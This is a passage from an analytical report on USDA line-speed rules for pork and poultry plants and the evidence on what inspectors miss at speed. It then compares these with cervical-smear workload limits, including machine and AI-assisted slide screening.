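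In *United Food & Commercial Workers Union, Local No. 663 v. USDA*, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which later sued over the poultry waivers, challenged both the reduction in inspectors at pork plants and the end of the speed limit, which it said would harm plant workers. On March 31, 2021, the federal district court in Minnesota agreed in part. It found the removal of the speed limit "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not properly justified.

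According to FSIS's account of the ruling, the court faulted how the agency had treated public comments. FSIS had invited comments on worker safety and then refused to consider them, saying it had no power to regulate worker safety. It had previously said that it could at least consider such effects, and it did not explain the change. The rule also required plants to attest each year that they monitored working conditions, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that worker safety was outside FSIS's authority.

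The court struck down only the part of the rule that removed the speed limit. The speed limit returned on June 30, 2021, but the maximum of three online inspectors stayed. The ruling is therefore not evidence that faster inspection had failed, and it did not reverse the larger loss of inspection time. The food-safety challenge to the system, *Center for Food Safety v. Perdue*, failed in California the following year.

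Some plants were soon running above the cap again. In November 2021 FSIS invited NSIS plants to apply for waivers to test ways of protecting workers at higher speeds. To qualify, a plant needed a good food safety record and no citation from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in the previous three years. Six plants received waivers between March and August 2022. Each was allowed the top speed it had requested, and these ranged from 1,206 to 1,450 hogs an hour. The six plants slaughtered about 19 percent of the country's market hogs in 2024.

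FSIS judged the first worker data too weak to use, and in February 2024 it changed the waivers to collect more. The resulting study of 574 workers, published in January 2025, found that faster lines reduced the risk of muscle and joint injuries or had no effect in five of the six plants, and increased it in the sixth. As in the poultry study, a higher piece rate was associated with a higher injury risk, and a plant can hold down the piece rate by adding staff.

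The two sides have drawn opposite conclusions from USDA's studies. Mark Lauritsen, a UFCW vice president, told the farm-policy journalist Chris Clayton that they confirmed the danger of faster lines. Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* reports a narrower objection from advocates at Vermont Law, who say the plants studied were fully staffed and most plants are not. Their criticism is stronger because the studies' reassuring result depends on staffing.

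The waivers were due to expire in January 2025. FSIS extended them to May, and in March USDA announced a further extension while it wrote a new rule. The six plants can keep their higher speeds until the rulemaking ends.

### The 2026 proposal

The proposal would let every NSIS plant choose its own speed. It would end the waivers, along with their entry conditions and the requirement to share extra test results with FSIS. It would also drop the yearly statement about working conditions. FSIS's middle estimate of the net benefit is $253 million a year.

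FSIS argues that the 2021 Minnesota ruling no longer stands because of a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Court held that an agency need not study the environmental effects of projects it has no authority to regulate, and FSIS argues that the same is true of worker safety. This is disputable because *Seven County* was about an environmental statute, while the Minnesota court objected to FSIS inviting comments and then ignoring them. As a fallback, FSIS now explains its change of position and argues from the worker study that a speed limit does little to prevent injuries. Unions have signalled that they will sue if the rule becomes final, according to Bloomberg Government.

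To assess food safety, FSIS compares violation rates at the six trial plants with those at large traditional plants. The trial plants did much better on general sanitation, where inspectors found violations in 0.73 percent of checks, compared with 5.86 percent at the traditional plants. They did worse on monitoring and correcting hazards, at 0.15 percent compared with 0.05 percent, though both rates are very low. *Salmonella* was present in 1.63 percent of the trial plants' chilled carcass samples, almost the same as the 1.66 percent that FSIS estimated nationally for 2010–2011.

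These results are reassuring about the plants, but they can't isolate the effect of speed, because the trial plants operated under a different inspection system from the traditional ones. FSIS could have made a better comparison by looking at the same trial plants with and without a speed cap. From June 30, 2021 until their waivers began, at least eight months later, these plants had to stay at or below 1,106 hogs an hour, with the same maximum of three online inspectors. FSIS's comparison covers only the periods before and after those months, when the cap did not apply to these plants.

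The Safe Food Coalition, whose members include consumer groups and UFCW, objects that "process control" has no clear meaning. FSIS dropped its *Salmonella* standard for hog carcasses in 2019 because it had found too few positives to justify the testing, and plants now design their own sampling programs. The coalition argues that without a common standard, inspectors will feel pressure to approve a plant's controls whatever its tests show. It adds that pork's estimated share of *Salmonella* illnesses rose from 9.3 to 11.7 percent in a decade. Carcasses could still be clean, because FSIS expects contamination to be more common on cut parts than on the carcasses they come from, but this also means a carcass test gives only weak assurance about the pork people buy.

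The industry's answer is mainly economic. The Meat Institute, the packers' trade group, says in *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* (2026) that the pork and poultry proposals will increase production and innovation and ease prices, and that it has supported such changes through four administrations. Lauritsen warned of a different result, in which packers close smaller and older plants because the faster ones can take over their work.

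By May 2026 the agency was reviewing 4,437 unique comments on the two proposals, out of 76,243 in all, according to FSIS (2026). As with poultry, the agency seems not to have issued a final pork rule by early December.

### The end of routine cutting

A separate pork rule, FSIS's *Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2026), has been in force since July 20, 2026. Under it, company sorters in NSIS plants and federal inspectors in traditional plants no longer have to cut the lymph nodes or feel the viscera of every hog. Inspectors may still cut a node when they choose to, according to The National Provisioner's *FSIS final rule shifts swine post-mortem inspection to a primarily visual model* (2026).

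FSIS gives two reasons. Cutting and handling can spread bacteria, and inspectors can recognize the diseases that make a carcass unfit by other changes in the body. It also notes that inspectors condemn very few hogs. *USDA Tells Pig Inspectors* (2026), a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks federal rules, reports a rate of about six in 10,000 between 2012 and 2023.

The first reason is plausible and fits FSIS's long-held view that bacteria are the main danger. The second is weaker. In 2019 the agency said it needed more information about public health before it could let plants stop the cutting, and it planned to collect it through waivers. It later decided that its condemnation records were enough. But those records count only condemned carcasses. An inspector who found a diseased node might have had part of the head trimmed off instead, so a low condemnation rate doesn't show how often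 cutting revealed something that inspectors would have missed by looking.

Published objections to the rule are hard to find, perhaps because the line-speed proposals drew most of the attention. But the rule also turns the staffing numbers in the traditional table into maximums, and PRIA reports that FSIS expects to remove one or two inspectors from the heads and one or two from the viscera at 14 traditional plants. On a line running at 1,106 hogs an hour with seven inspectors, that would leave three to five, or 9.8 to 16.3 inspector-seconds per hog. At the low end, a hog in a traditional plant would get no more federal inspection time than one in an NSIS plant, without the company sorting that was supposed to justify using fewer inspectors in NSIS plants.

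The company's check is shrinking too. FSIS estimates that NSIS plants could manage with three to five fewer sorters on each line. In 2019, it defended the loss of federal inspectors partly by pointing to the work company sorters would do.

### The power to slow the line

With no cap on line speed, the inspector in charge would be the main protection for inspection time. FSIS's 2026 proposal rewords the 2019 rule on this official's power to slow the line. The grounds for doing so are the same as in the poultry proposal, and they don't clearly cover healthy, well-presented animals that arrive too fast. This gap matters more for pork because chicken plants would still have a limit of 175 birds a minute. Employers who let staff pause a stream of AI output also have to decide whether a lack of time to check it is reason enough to pause.

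The Safe Food Coalition worries that the new wording would take the power to slow a line away from other inspectors. But the older regulation already gave that power to the inspector in charge alone, so this may not be a change. The coalition's practical question is more serious: who can slow a line when the inspector in charge, who may cover several plants, is somewhere else?

It is not known how often inspectors use the power to slow the line. FSIS says inspectors in charge document the slowdowns they order for contamination or persistent defects, but it does not seem to have published a count. In Food Safety News' *Final hog rule sent off to the Federal Register* (2019), USDA's Mindy Brashears said inspectors would slow or even stop the line if sorters cut the lymph nodes badly. A count would help test that assurance, though a low one could mean either that plants were well run or that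 inspectors were reluctant to act.

Inspectors may be reluctant to slow the line. At 1,276 hogs an hour, a ten-minute stop holds up more than 200 animals, and everyone in the plant knows who ordered it. The coalition says that the cost of interrupting a large plant, together with the government's recent cancellation of inspectors' union contracts, raises the risk of intimidation and retaliation. It also quotes a federal inspector who said in 2018 that lines were usually "running so fast it is impossible to see anything on the carcass". The quotation doesn't identify the species, and it describes difficulty seeing, not pressure to keep quiet. The inspectors' own union, AFGE, is not a member of the coalition. It is therefore plausible that inspectors feel unable to slow a pork line, but the case rests mostly on inference from their position.

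## What is known about defects missed on faster meat lines

Nobody seems to have published an American study of how many defective carcasses inspectors miss at different line speeds. USDA relies mostly on *Salmonella* tests and violation records. European researchers have studied inspection more closely, and some found high miss rates even where inspectors had plenty of time. The claim that less time led to more missed defects is therefore plausible but unproven, and lack of time is not the only reason inspectors miss defects.

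### *Salmonella* at 97 chicken plants

FSIS's 2026 poultry proposal relies heavily on one contracted study, *Higher line speed in young chicken slaughter establishments* (Cox, 2021). Cox analyzed data from July 2018 to July 2019 for 97 plants in the New Poultry Inspection System. The veterinarian at each plant filled in a weekly questionnaire about line speeds, and FSIS supplied its routine *Salmonella* test results for carcasses and its records of violations. Cox averaged each plant's results over the year and looked for a relationship between speed and contamination.

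Line speed had almost no correlation with positive *Salmonella* samples (0.0047, where zero means no linear relationship and one means a perfect one). Plants averaged about 0.04 positive samples per day of testing, whatever their speed. When a machine-learning method was used to hold the plants' other recorded characteristics constant, the fastest plants had slightly less *Salmonella*, which Cox attributed to some unidentified variable. Violations for food safety and process control were no more common at faster plants either.

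This is good evidence that letting well-run plants go up to 175 birds a minute would not cause a surge in contaminated chicken. It also fits the 1987 view of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, that faster lines had probably not made poultry more contaminated. The council still wanted more studies before anyone declared line speed irrelevant to public health.

The study is much weaker as evidence about speed in general, because the fast plants needed waivers, and a waiver required good *Salmonella* results. One of the original pilot plants lost its waiver in 2018 for failing to meet that requirement. If speed did cause contamination at some plants, those plants were the least likely to get or keep a waiver, and so to appear among the fast plants in the data.

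Cox acknowledges that the results reflect the waiver conditions as well as the speed. In WATTAgNet's *Study*, a trade-press report on the research, Cox described the question as whether faster plants carry more risk while operating under the waiver criteria. The headline of the National Chicken Council's *New study confirms no association between higher line speeds* omits this qualification, which matters because the 2026 proposal would drop most of those criteria.

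A small effect of speed would also have been hard to detect, because many of the plants ran at or near 140 birds a minute and their *Salmonella* rates differed widely for reasons the data could not explain. Cox had no data on flock health or inspection practices, and too little for a detailed before-and-after analysis of plants that sped up. The paper nevertheless concludes that higher speeds "do not cause increased Salmonella risk" under the conditions studied, but a comparison between plants cannot establish this.

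Even a perfect study of *Salmonella* would provide little evidence about inspectors, because they cannot see bacteria at any line speed and an online inspector could miss every tumor without changing the test results. The plant has also washed and chilled the bird before the test. Boynton, Haro and colleagues (2024), in *FSIS Poultry Exploratory Sampling Program Report*, tested carcasses as they entered the evisceration line and again after chilling, and found that the incidence of *Salmonella* fell by 92 percent.

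*Bio-Mapping Indicators and Pathogen Loads in a Commercial Broiler Processing Facility*, a study of one plant with a waiver to run at 175 birds per minute, has the same problem. It reports very low bacterial counts after chilling and infers that higher speed does not increase the risk of illness, but the experiment compared stronger and weaker antimicrobial treatments, not faster and slower lines.

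Violation records are closer to what an inspector sees, since they include visible feces and signs of septicemia, or blood poisoning. But a violation enters the records only if an inspector notices it, so if inspectors on fast lines overlook more, the plant's record could look better. Offline inspectors, who have more time, provide some protection against this, but they see only a small sample of the birds.

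Cox also found that none of the other recorded variables, including violations for visible feces, significantly predicted *Salmonella*. This supports FSIS's view that looking at carcasses is a poor way to control bacteria. It also means that a good *Salmonella* result can't replace a measurement of visible defects.

### What the pilot plants showed

The case for faster lines originally came from the HIMP pilot. FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP)* (2011) compared the 20 chicken plants in the pilot with 64 traditional plants of similar size, speed and location. Violations for visible feces were about half as common in the pilot plants, and the rate of positive *Salmonella* tests was about 20 percent lower. FSIS found no relationship between *Salmonella* and line speed.

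The two groups of plants differed less in their actual speeds than in their legal limits. The pilot plants averaged 131 birds a minute, and the comparison plants averaged 115. Some pilot lines ran at 175 or slightly above, but much of the experience FSIS cites to support that speed came from slower lines.

The evaluation also contains the closest thing to an American measurement of what online inspectors miss. In the pilot, an offline inspector sampled ten birds at a time just before they reached the online inspector, and checked them for feces and for septicemia or toxemia, a related condition. These samples give an estimate of how many defective birds reached the online inspector. The table compares the offline and online inspectors' findings over two years.

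| Defect | Found by offline inspectors, per million birds checked | Found by online inspectors, per million birds inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Visible feces | 783 | 9 |
| Septicemia or toxemia | 8.4 | 0.04 |

If the samples were representative, about 2.3 million birds with visible feces reached the online inspectors, who recorded 26,815 of them, or 1.2 percent. About 25,000 birds with septicemia or toxemia reached the inspectors, who recorded 125, or 0.5 percent. FSIS did not make this calculation. It cited the two counts as proof that online inspectors can identify such birds, and concluded that a second online inspector on each line was unnecessary.

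The fecal figure probably understates how well the online inspectors detected feces. All 20 plants had their own control point for feces after the online inspector, so the inspector did not write a violation record for a contaminated bird. Many inspectors may have seen feces and left the plant to deal with it. This explanation works less well for septicemia, because 12 of the plants had their control point for it before the inspector. The offline estimate for septicemia comes from only 32 birds, so it is imprecise, but even if the true rate were half as high, online inspectors would have recorded only about one affected bird in 100. Offline inspectors could also examine a bird more closely than anyone can on a moving line.

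These figures suggest that the final look caught very little, at least in the records. They don't show that speed was the reason, since FSIS published no matching figures for slower lines with one inspector. They also don't show that the pilot plants sold worse chicken. Before the pilot began, a contractor measured defects on birds that had already passed traditional inspection. The plant that ranked 12th of 16, from best to worst, had visible feces on 1.5 percent of its passed birds, compared with 0.08 percent in the pilot's offline samples. Company sorting and washing may have done far more than the online inspector to keep defects out of the chiller.

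That comparison depends on two groups of examiners being equally strict, and there is reason to doubt that they were. *Food Safety* (2001), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the pilot's early results. The contractor's data showed that most of the 11 pilot plants failed the standard for feces and that none met all seven standards for visible defects. FSIS inspectors examined birds at ten of those plants and found that seven plants met six of the standards. An early FSIS fact sheet reported that, at seven plants, the share of birds with *Salmonella* fell from 6.1 to 5.5 percent after the switch, while defects such as feathers and oil glands rose by 26 percent.

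GAO concluded that the pilot could not show whether the new inspection was as good as the old. FSIS had no control group and relied on volunteer plants, which made up about 6 percent of the country's young chicken plants. Many plants had added antimicrobial rinses after the project began, so a fall in bacteria might have had nothing to do with inspection. But more than half of the inspectors and veterinarians GAO surveyed in the pilot thought the new system was as good as the old one or somewhat better.

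GAO was still dissatisfied twelve years later, when its *Food Safety* (2013) found that USDA had not thoroughly evaluated the pilots over time, despite promising to. According to the news report *USDA criticized for work on poultry plant food safety project*, USDA had not evaluated the five turkey plants at all, yet its proposed rule cited experience from both chicken and turkey plants. Al Almanza, then head of FSIS, defended the plan in Government Executive's *USDA* (2013), citing the lower rates of feces and *Salmonella* and predicting at least 5,000 fewer foodborne illnesses a year.

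A 2013 audit by USDA's Inspector General found that FSIS had not properly assessed whether the hog pilot improved food safety. It also found that three of the pilot's five plants were among the ten pork plants with the most violations. This is a bad sign, although plants that get more checks also tend to collect more violations. In 2014, FSIS published its *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP) for Market Hogs*.

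### Studies closer to the inspector's eye

Poultry inspection is fast in Finland, which does not have the American line-speed limit. For *Prerequisites of inspection conditions for uniform post-mortem inspection in broiler chicken slaughterhouses*, Törmä, Lundén and colleagues (2021) visited the four plants that slaughter more than 99 percent of Finnish broilers. Each inspector had between 0.28 and 0.90 seconds per bird. In one plant, nobody could properly inspect the inside of the carcasses. In the other three, inspectors could tilt only a few of the suspicious birds to look inside.

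Most of these plants also gave inspectors other work, such as putting dropped birds back on their shackles. In one plant, this took up almost half of the inspection time.

But a Finnish bird passes several inspectors. The slower plants averaged three on the line and the faster ones six, split between stations before and after evisceration. Each bird got 1.7 to 2.7 seconds of their combined time, or 1.4 to 1.7 seconds excluding their other tasks. An American bird on a line running at 175 birds per minute gets 0.34 seconds from its one online inspector. The Finnish inspectors are plant employees working under an official veterinarian, so a fair comparison would also count the time of American company sorters. Still, European practice only weakly supports running a fast line with a single inspector.

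Törmä and colleagues did not measure missed defects, and they found no studies of the minimum time an inspector needs. They point out that a person takes about 0.2 seconds to react to a simple visual signal, and longer to choose between responses. An inspector has to notice one of many possible defects, decide whether it matters and act on it, so 0.28 seconds seems very short.

The Dutch researchers Harbers, Smeets and colleagues (1992) came closer to testing the effect of time. *A comparative study into procedures for postmortem inspection for finishing pigs* used 31,682 pigs to compare three procedures: visual inspection only, the normal European procedure with feeling and cutting, and the normal procedure with extra time. The researchers used the extra-time inspection as the standard for judging the other two.

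The two quicker procedures caught between zero and 76 percent of what the longer inspection found, depending on the abnormality. This is the best evidence here that inspectors find more when they have more time. But agreement between inspections was often poor, so some apparent misses may have been disagreements about what counted as an abnormality. The experiment also involved pigs, which get seconds of inspection rather than fractions of a second, and it can't show how many more defects an inspector would miss with each reduction in time.

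For most abnormalities, the visual procedure did about as well as the one that included feeling and cutting. *Development and test of a visual-only meat inspection system for heavy pigs* (Ghidini, Zanardi and colleagues, 2018) describes an Italian trial in which specially trained veterinarians inspected about 38,900 pigs by eye, and official veterinarians then inspected the same pigs by the traditional method. The visual inspection recorded more lesions, 52 per 100 pigs compared with 42 for the traditional method.

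Both groups of veterinarians saw the same pigs on the same line, but the trained veterinarians recorded 674 injuries and the official veterinarians recorded 103. The official veterinarians recorded more pneumonia and hepatitis. The trained veterinarians had practiced on about 5,000 carcasses each and followed written guidelines on what to record, and the gap in injuries probably has more to do with recording habits than eyesight. The trial therefore doesn't show that cutting makes inspectors worse. Training and instructions can evidently change the number of recorded defects a great deal without any change in line speed.

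In *Validation of Computer Vision Systems for Detecting Meat Inspection Findings*, Danish researchers Alban, Lund and colleagues compared how well inspectors and cameras detected feces on 69,215 pig carcasses from 16 working days in 2024. Nobody knew which carcasses were contaminated, so the researchers used a latent class model, which estimates the truth from the pattern of agreement and disagreement between the two methods.

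The cameras caught an estimated 31.6 percent of contaminated carcasses, and the official inspectors caught an estimated 22.0 percent. The cameras wrongly flagged about two clean carcasses in 100, while the inspectors wrongly flagged fewer than one. The cameras also had trouble telling oil from feces, although the plant has to remove both. These estimates come from a model, and some of the researchers worked for the institute that built the cameras or for a Danish farming and food industry body. But even if the inspectors' true detection rate were twice the estimate, they would still miss more than half of the fecal contamination.

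The Danish inspectors were not especially rushed. *Cameras and AI to enhance the meat inspection process*, a poster by Lund, Dam and colleagues on the same system with very similar results, reports a line speed of 428 pigs an hour with three inspectors. That is about 25 inspector-seconds per pig, slightly more than a traditional American plant provides at top speed. The inspectors did not spend all of that time searching for feces, because they also had to look for disease and other defects. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether returning to the old line speeds would make visual inspection reliable.

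### A quick look at every bird or a careful look at a few

A standard model of visual search shows how much a shorter look could cost. It assumes that the eye moves over the carcass at random, so at each moment the inspector has the same chance of landing on the defect, however long the search has already lasted. The chance of finding a defect within t seconds is then:

P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/T)

T is the average time the inspector would need to find that defect with no time limit. Researchers do not seem to have measured T for poultry defects, so the values in this table are illustrative. The columns use the times per bird for four inspectors at 140 birds a minute, one inspector at 140 and one at 175.

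| Average search time (T) | Found in 1.71 seconds | Found in 0.43 seconds | Found in 0.34 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds (obvious defect) | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| 0.5 seconds | 97% | 58% | 50% |
| 2 seconds (subtle defect) | 58% | 19% | 16% |

For a defect that takes half a second to find on average, removing three of the four inspectors lowers detection by 39 percentage points. Raising the speed from 140 to 175 birds a minute lowers it by another eight. Neither change has much effect on the detection of an obvious defect. Both sides could therefore be right about different defects, since inspectors may reliably catch a badly diseased bird at 175 a minute but miss a small smear of feces.

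Some of the model's assumptions favor the inspector. The model allows no time for reacting or deciding. If reacting took 0.2 seconds of each look, the middle row would fall to 95, 37 and 25 percent. That adjustment may be too large, since an inspector can start looking at the next bird while still reacting to the last. The model also assumes that the defect is somewhere the inspector can see, but an inspector who never opens or tilts a carcass cannot find a defect inside it, however long the search.

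FSIS's alternative is to check a few birds carefully. If a share p of the birds has a defect, and an inspector examines n randomly chosen birds and never misses the defect, the chance of finding at least one defective bird is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the early pilot, according to GAO, an offline inspector examined 80 birds per line per shift, in eight samples of ten. With 80 birds, the inspector has a 55 percent chance of finding a defect that affects 1 percent of birds, and an 8 percent chance of finding one that affects 0.1 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the rarer defect, the inspector would need to examine about 3,000 birds, which would take more than 37 shifts.

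The sample also removes almost no defective birds itself. At 175 birds a minute, a line carries 84,000 birds in eight hours. If 1 percent of them, or 840, are defective, the sample will contain an average of 0.8 defective birds. An online inspector who catches half of the defective birds would remove 420. The sample is useful because it can reveal a fault in the process, such as a badly adjusted machine, that the plant can then fix for every later bird. It is most likely to reveal faults that are common or last a long time, and it may miss a short burst of contamination between samples.

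Whether USDA is right to prefer offline work therefore depends on what share of defects the online inspector catches. Moving staff off the line gives up a lot if the inspector catches half of them. But if the inspector catches about 1 percent, as the pilot's records seem to imply, online inspection would remove only eight of those 840 birds, and USDA would be right to want its staff elsewhere. FSIS has not made this argument, perhaps because it would have to admit that the inspection required by law accomplishes very little.

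Ghidini and colleagues note that the bacteria behind most serious foodborne risk today, such as *Salmonella*, don't come with lesions that an inspector could see, so neither kind of visual check detects them. An increase in missed tumors and bruises could therefore make few people ill. Consumers might still object, and the law requires inspectors to keep diseased and dirty carcasses out of the food supply whether or not they would make anyone sick.

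### The study nobody has done

A study of miss rates and line speed would need to vary the speed within the same plant, in random order, so that differences between plants could not explain the result. It should also vary the number of online inspectors. Veterinarians who did not know the speed would carefully re-examine birds that had passed. They would also examine birds just before the inspector's station, to separate what the inspector missed from what the sorters had already removed.

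The main practical difficulty is that defects are rare. If 0.08 percent of birds arrive with visible feces, as in the pilot, researchers would have to examine about 750,000 birds to find 600 contaminated ones. Planting marked defective birds on the line and retrieving them before the chiller would be easier. With about 600 planted birds at each speed, researchers could usually identify a fall in the detection rate from 58 to 50 percent. They would have to spread the planted birds thinly, since inspectors who see an unusual number of defective birds may start looking harder.

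According to GAO, the managers of two large chicken plants in FSIS's original pilot proposed running half of their lines under traditional inspection and half under the new system. FSIS refused because it wanted each plant under a single system and thought running two would be too difficult. Both plants withdrew from the pilot.

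## Cervical smears: a legal limit on how many slides one person may read

US law allows a person who screens cervical smears to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and it requires someone to re-examine a share of the slides that the reader passed as normal. Researchers have also run the kind of experiment that meat inspection lacks, in which the same readers worked at increasing speeds while colleagues looked for what the readers had missed.

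A cervical smear, or Pap test, checks for abnormal cells that could develop into cancer. A clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide and stains them. A cytotechnologist, called a reader here, then examines the slide under a microscope. The slide may hold 5,000 to 100,000 cells. The reader usually signs off on a normal slide alone and sends an abnormal one to a pathologist for the final diagnosis. More than nine in ten slides are normal, so most women's results depend on one reader.

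### The 100-slide limit

In November 1987, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on "cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that some laboratories paid readers by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), and the 100-slide limit became a central part of the new rules.

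A reader must spread the 100 slides over at least eight hours, which allows an average of 4.8 minutes each. Someone who reads for only four hours may examine up to 50. The limit applies to the reader's combined work at all laboratories.

A limit on each person's workload protects review time in a way that a line-speed limit does not. FSIS could cut the online inspectors on a chicken line from four to one because the rules limited only the speed of the line. If they had capped each inspector at 35 birds a minute, the rate under the old four-inspector system, a line running at 140 would still need four people. The traditional staffing tables for hogs and cattle work much like a personal cap, but the new hog system does not use them.

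The limit has a weak basis. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, attributes it to expert opinion. A later government study timed 102 readers, and their median time for a full slide implied a daily total close to 100. But that study, like USDA's 1968 study of poultry inspectors, measured how long people take without testing how fast they can work before they start to miss things.

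CLIA therefore treats 100 as a ceiling. The pathologist in charge must set a limit for each reader based on that person's performance, and reassess it every six months. In practice this seems less effective than intended. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, told Paxton that 95 to 99 percent of readers had the maximum as their personal limit. When a reader exceeds the limit, the laboratory must rescreen everything that person read that day, but Bredt had never seen a laboratory catch a violation itself.

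### Reading passed slides again

To judge a reader's performance, the laboratory has someone re-examine 10 percent of the slides the reader called negative. It also compares the reader's abnormal findings with the pathologist's diagnoses. When a patient is found to have a new high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must re-examine all of that patient's negative slides from the previous five years.

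Rescreening makes it possible to estimate a miss rate. Let m be the number of missed abnormal slides that it finds, r the share of passed slides that it covers, and s the share of misses that the second reader catches. The estimated total of missed slides is then:

M = m ÷ (r × s)

If the first reader misses M abnormal slides and correctly flags F, the miss rate is M ÷ (M + F). Suppose F is 600 and rescreening 10 percent of the passed slides turns up three misses. If the second reader catches every miss in that sample, the first reader missed about 30 slides, a miss rate of 4.8 percent. But Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, cite an estimate that rescreening catches only 30 percent of misses. In that case, the first reader missed about 100 slides, a miss rate of 14.3 percent. An estimate based on three slides is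 also imprecise, so a laboratory needs to rescreen many slides to tell whether a high miss rate is due to carelessness or chance.

Laboratories can do this because they keep the slides. A chicken leaves the plant within days, and FSIS's offline samples measure the plant's whole process, not what a particular inspector missed.

Better estimates come from trials in which a panel of experts establishes the right answer for every slide. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes one that the equipment maker Hologic ran at four laboratories. Twelve teams, each with one reader and one pathologist, examined slides under ordinary microscopes. They called 9.9 percent of the abnormal slides normal. The rate was 26 percent for slides with ambiguous changes and 3 percent for high-grade lesions, the precancerous changes that matter most. Over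 a third of the trial's slides were abnormal, far more than a laboratory normally sees, so the rates in routine work could differ.

### When a machine picks the cells

Since 2003, laboratories have been able to use a machine to select the parts of a slide that the reader sees first. Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System scans the slide and picks 22 fields of view, using features such as the size and darkness of each cell's nucleus. A competing system, FocalPoint, picks ten. If the reader finds nothing abnormal in those fields, the laboratory can report the slide as negative. Otherwise, the reader must examine the whole slide, which is called full manual review.

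This triage can fail because the machine doesn't select the abnormal cells, or because the reader sees them and thinks they are normal. An earlier trial that Elsheikh and colleagues discuss found that in most misses, the machine had selected abnormal cells but the reader passed the slide as normal. Some laboratories found more disease after adopting the imager, including one that reported 38 percent more high-grade lesions, but others found no improvement over manual reading, according to *Does the ThinPrep Imaging System increase the detection of high-risk HPV-positive ASC-US*.

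The FDA originally allowed 200 slides a day on Hologic's machine and 170 on FocalPoint. Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, points out that nobody in the makers' trials had read that many. The trial with the highest daily average, 230 slides, calculated it by scaling up the output of a reader who worked about four hours a day to eight hours, without allowing for fatigue or breaks. Elsheikh also estimates that at 200 slides a day, handling the slide and using the computer would take 91 of the 144 seconds available per slide, leaving 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each.

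Laboratories disagreed about how to count these slides, so in 2010 FDA issued *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*. Under this guidance, a slide counts as half if the reader checks only the fields the machine selected, as one if the reader examines the whole slide without them, and as one and a half if the reader does both. The daily total may not exceed 100. If a share f of imaged slides goes to full review, the daily maximum is 100 ÷ (0.5 + f) slides. A reader who fully reviews a quarter of the slides can read 133 a day, and one who fully reviews none can read 200.

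The count allows for the extra work of a full review. But it also means that a laboratory or reader trying to get through as many slides as possible can read many more by doing fewer full reviews. FDA warns laboratories never to use the limit as a target, but the warning doesn't remove this incentive.

### What happened when readers sped up

Elsheikh and colleagues tested the effect of a higher workload at an Indianapolis laboratory. Three readers, with 2.5 to 18.5 years of experience, used the ThinPrep imager to screen 9,667 slides over eight weeks. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for the next three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to aim for about 15 percent more but stressed that this was not a quota. The laboratory's other readers rescreened every slide.

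| Measure | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per reader per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Missed abnormal slides found by rescreening | 11 | 21 |

The paper reports that the share of slides the readers called abnormal fell from 10.4 to 8.3 percent, but its figures for the last phase are inconsistent. One table implies 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6 percent, and another gives 300, which would be 9.7 percent. The fall is statistically significant if the count was 267, but it could easily be due to chance if it was 300.

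The number of misses nearly doubled, but this increase was also not statistically significant. The researchers made it significant by tripling both counts to allow for imperfect rescreening. This isn't valid, because multiplying the counts adds no evidence.

Other details make the loss of accuracy more believable. Among slides that readers called ambiguous, the share that tested positive for high-risk human papillomavirus, the cause of most cervical cancer, rose from 48 to 59 percent. This suggests that the readers had begun to pass less obvious cases as normal. In interviews afterwards, they said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have prompted a full review, and had stopped glancing beyond the machine's fields. Two used timers to keep up their pace. Readers sometimes could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

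Under the FDA's later counting method, most of the slides count as half a slide each, so the fastest phase comes to about 83 slides a day. That is almost exactly the legal maximum for the 6.7 hours a day the readers spent screening, so any drop in their accuracy would have occurred at a speed the law still allows.

Elsheikh told federal advisers in 2012 that a team led by Levi had repeated the experiment with three readers on the FocalPoint machine. The daily workload rose from 77 to 114 slides, full reviews fell from 38 to 19 percent, and the share of slides called abnormal fell from 15.5 to 10.5 percent. This is useful support, but Elsheikh was a co-author, the two studies together covered only six readers, and neither had a comparison group working at a steady speed over the same weeks.

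In 2011 an American Society of Cytopathology task force chaired by Elsheikh recommended a much lower workload. A laboratory's readers should average no more than 70 slides a day by FDA's count, which is 100 imaged slides if a fifth of them get a full review. No one should screen for more than seven hours a day, and at least 15 percent of imaged slides should get a full review. This minimum is sensible because skipping full reviews was one of the main ways readers had gained speed. Three other professional societies endorsed the recommendations, but the federal limit stayed at 100.

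### AI-read slides

In early 2024 FDA authorized Hologic's Genius system, which photographs the whole slide and uses an AI model to pick out individual cells. The reader sees a gallery of 30 images, with more available, and can browse the full image of the slide. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) tells readers to view every gallery image, because the system does not rank them. Each case counts as half a slide, so a reader may read up to 200 cases a day.

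In the trial at four laboratories, the teams called 8.3 percent of abnormal slides normal with Genius and 9.9 percent with a microscope. The difference was not statistically significant, and readers at one laboratory did worse with the AI. But the teams were clearly better with Genius at recognizing high-grade disease as high-grade, with sensitivity rising from 74.0 to 81.5 percent.

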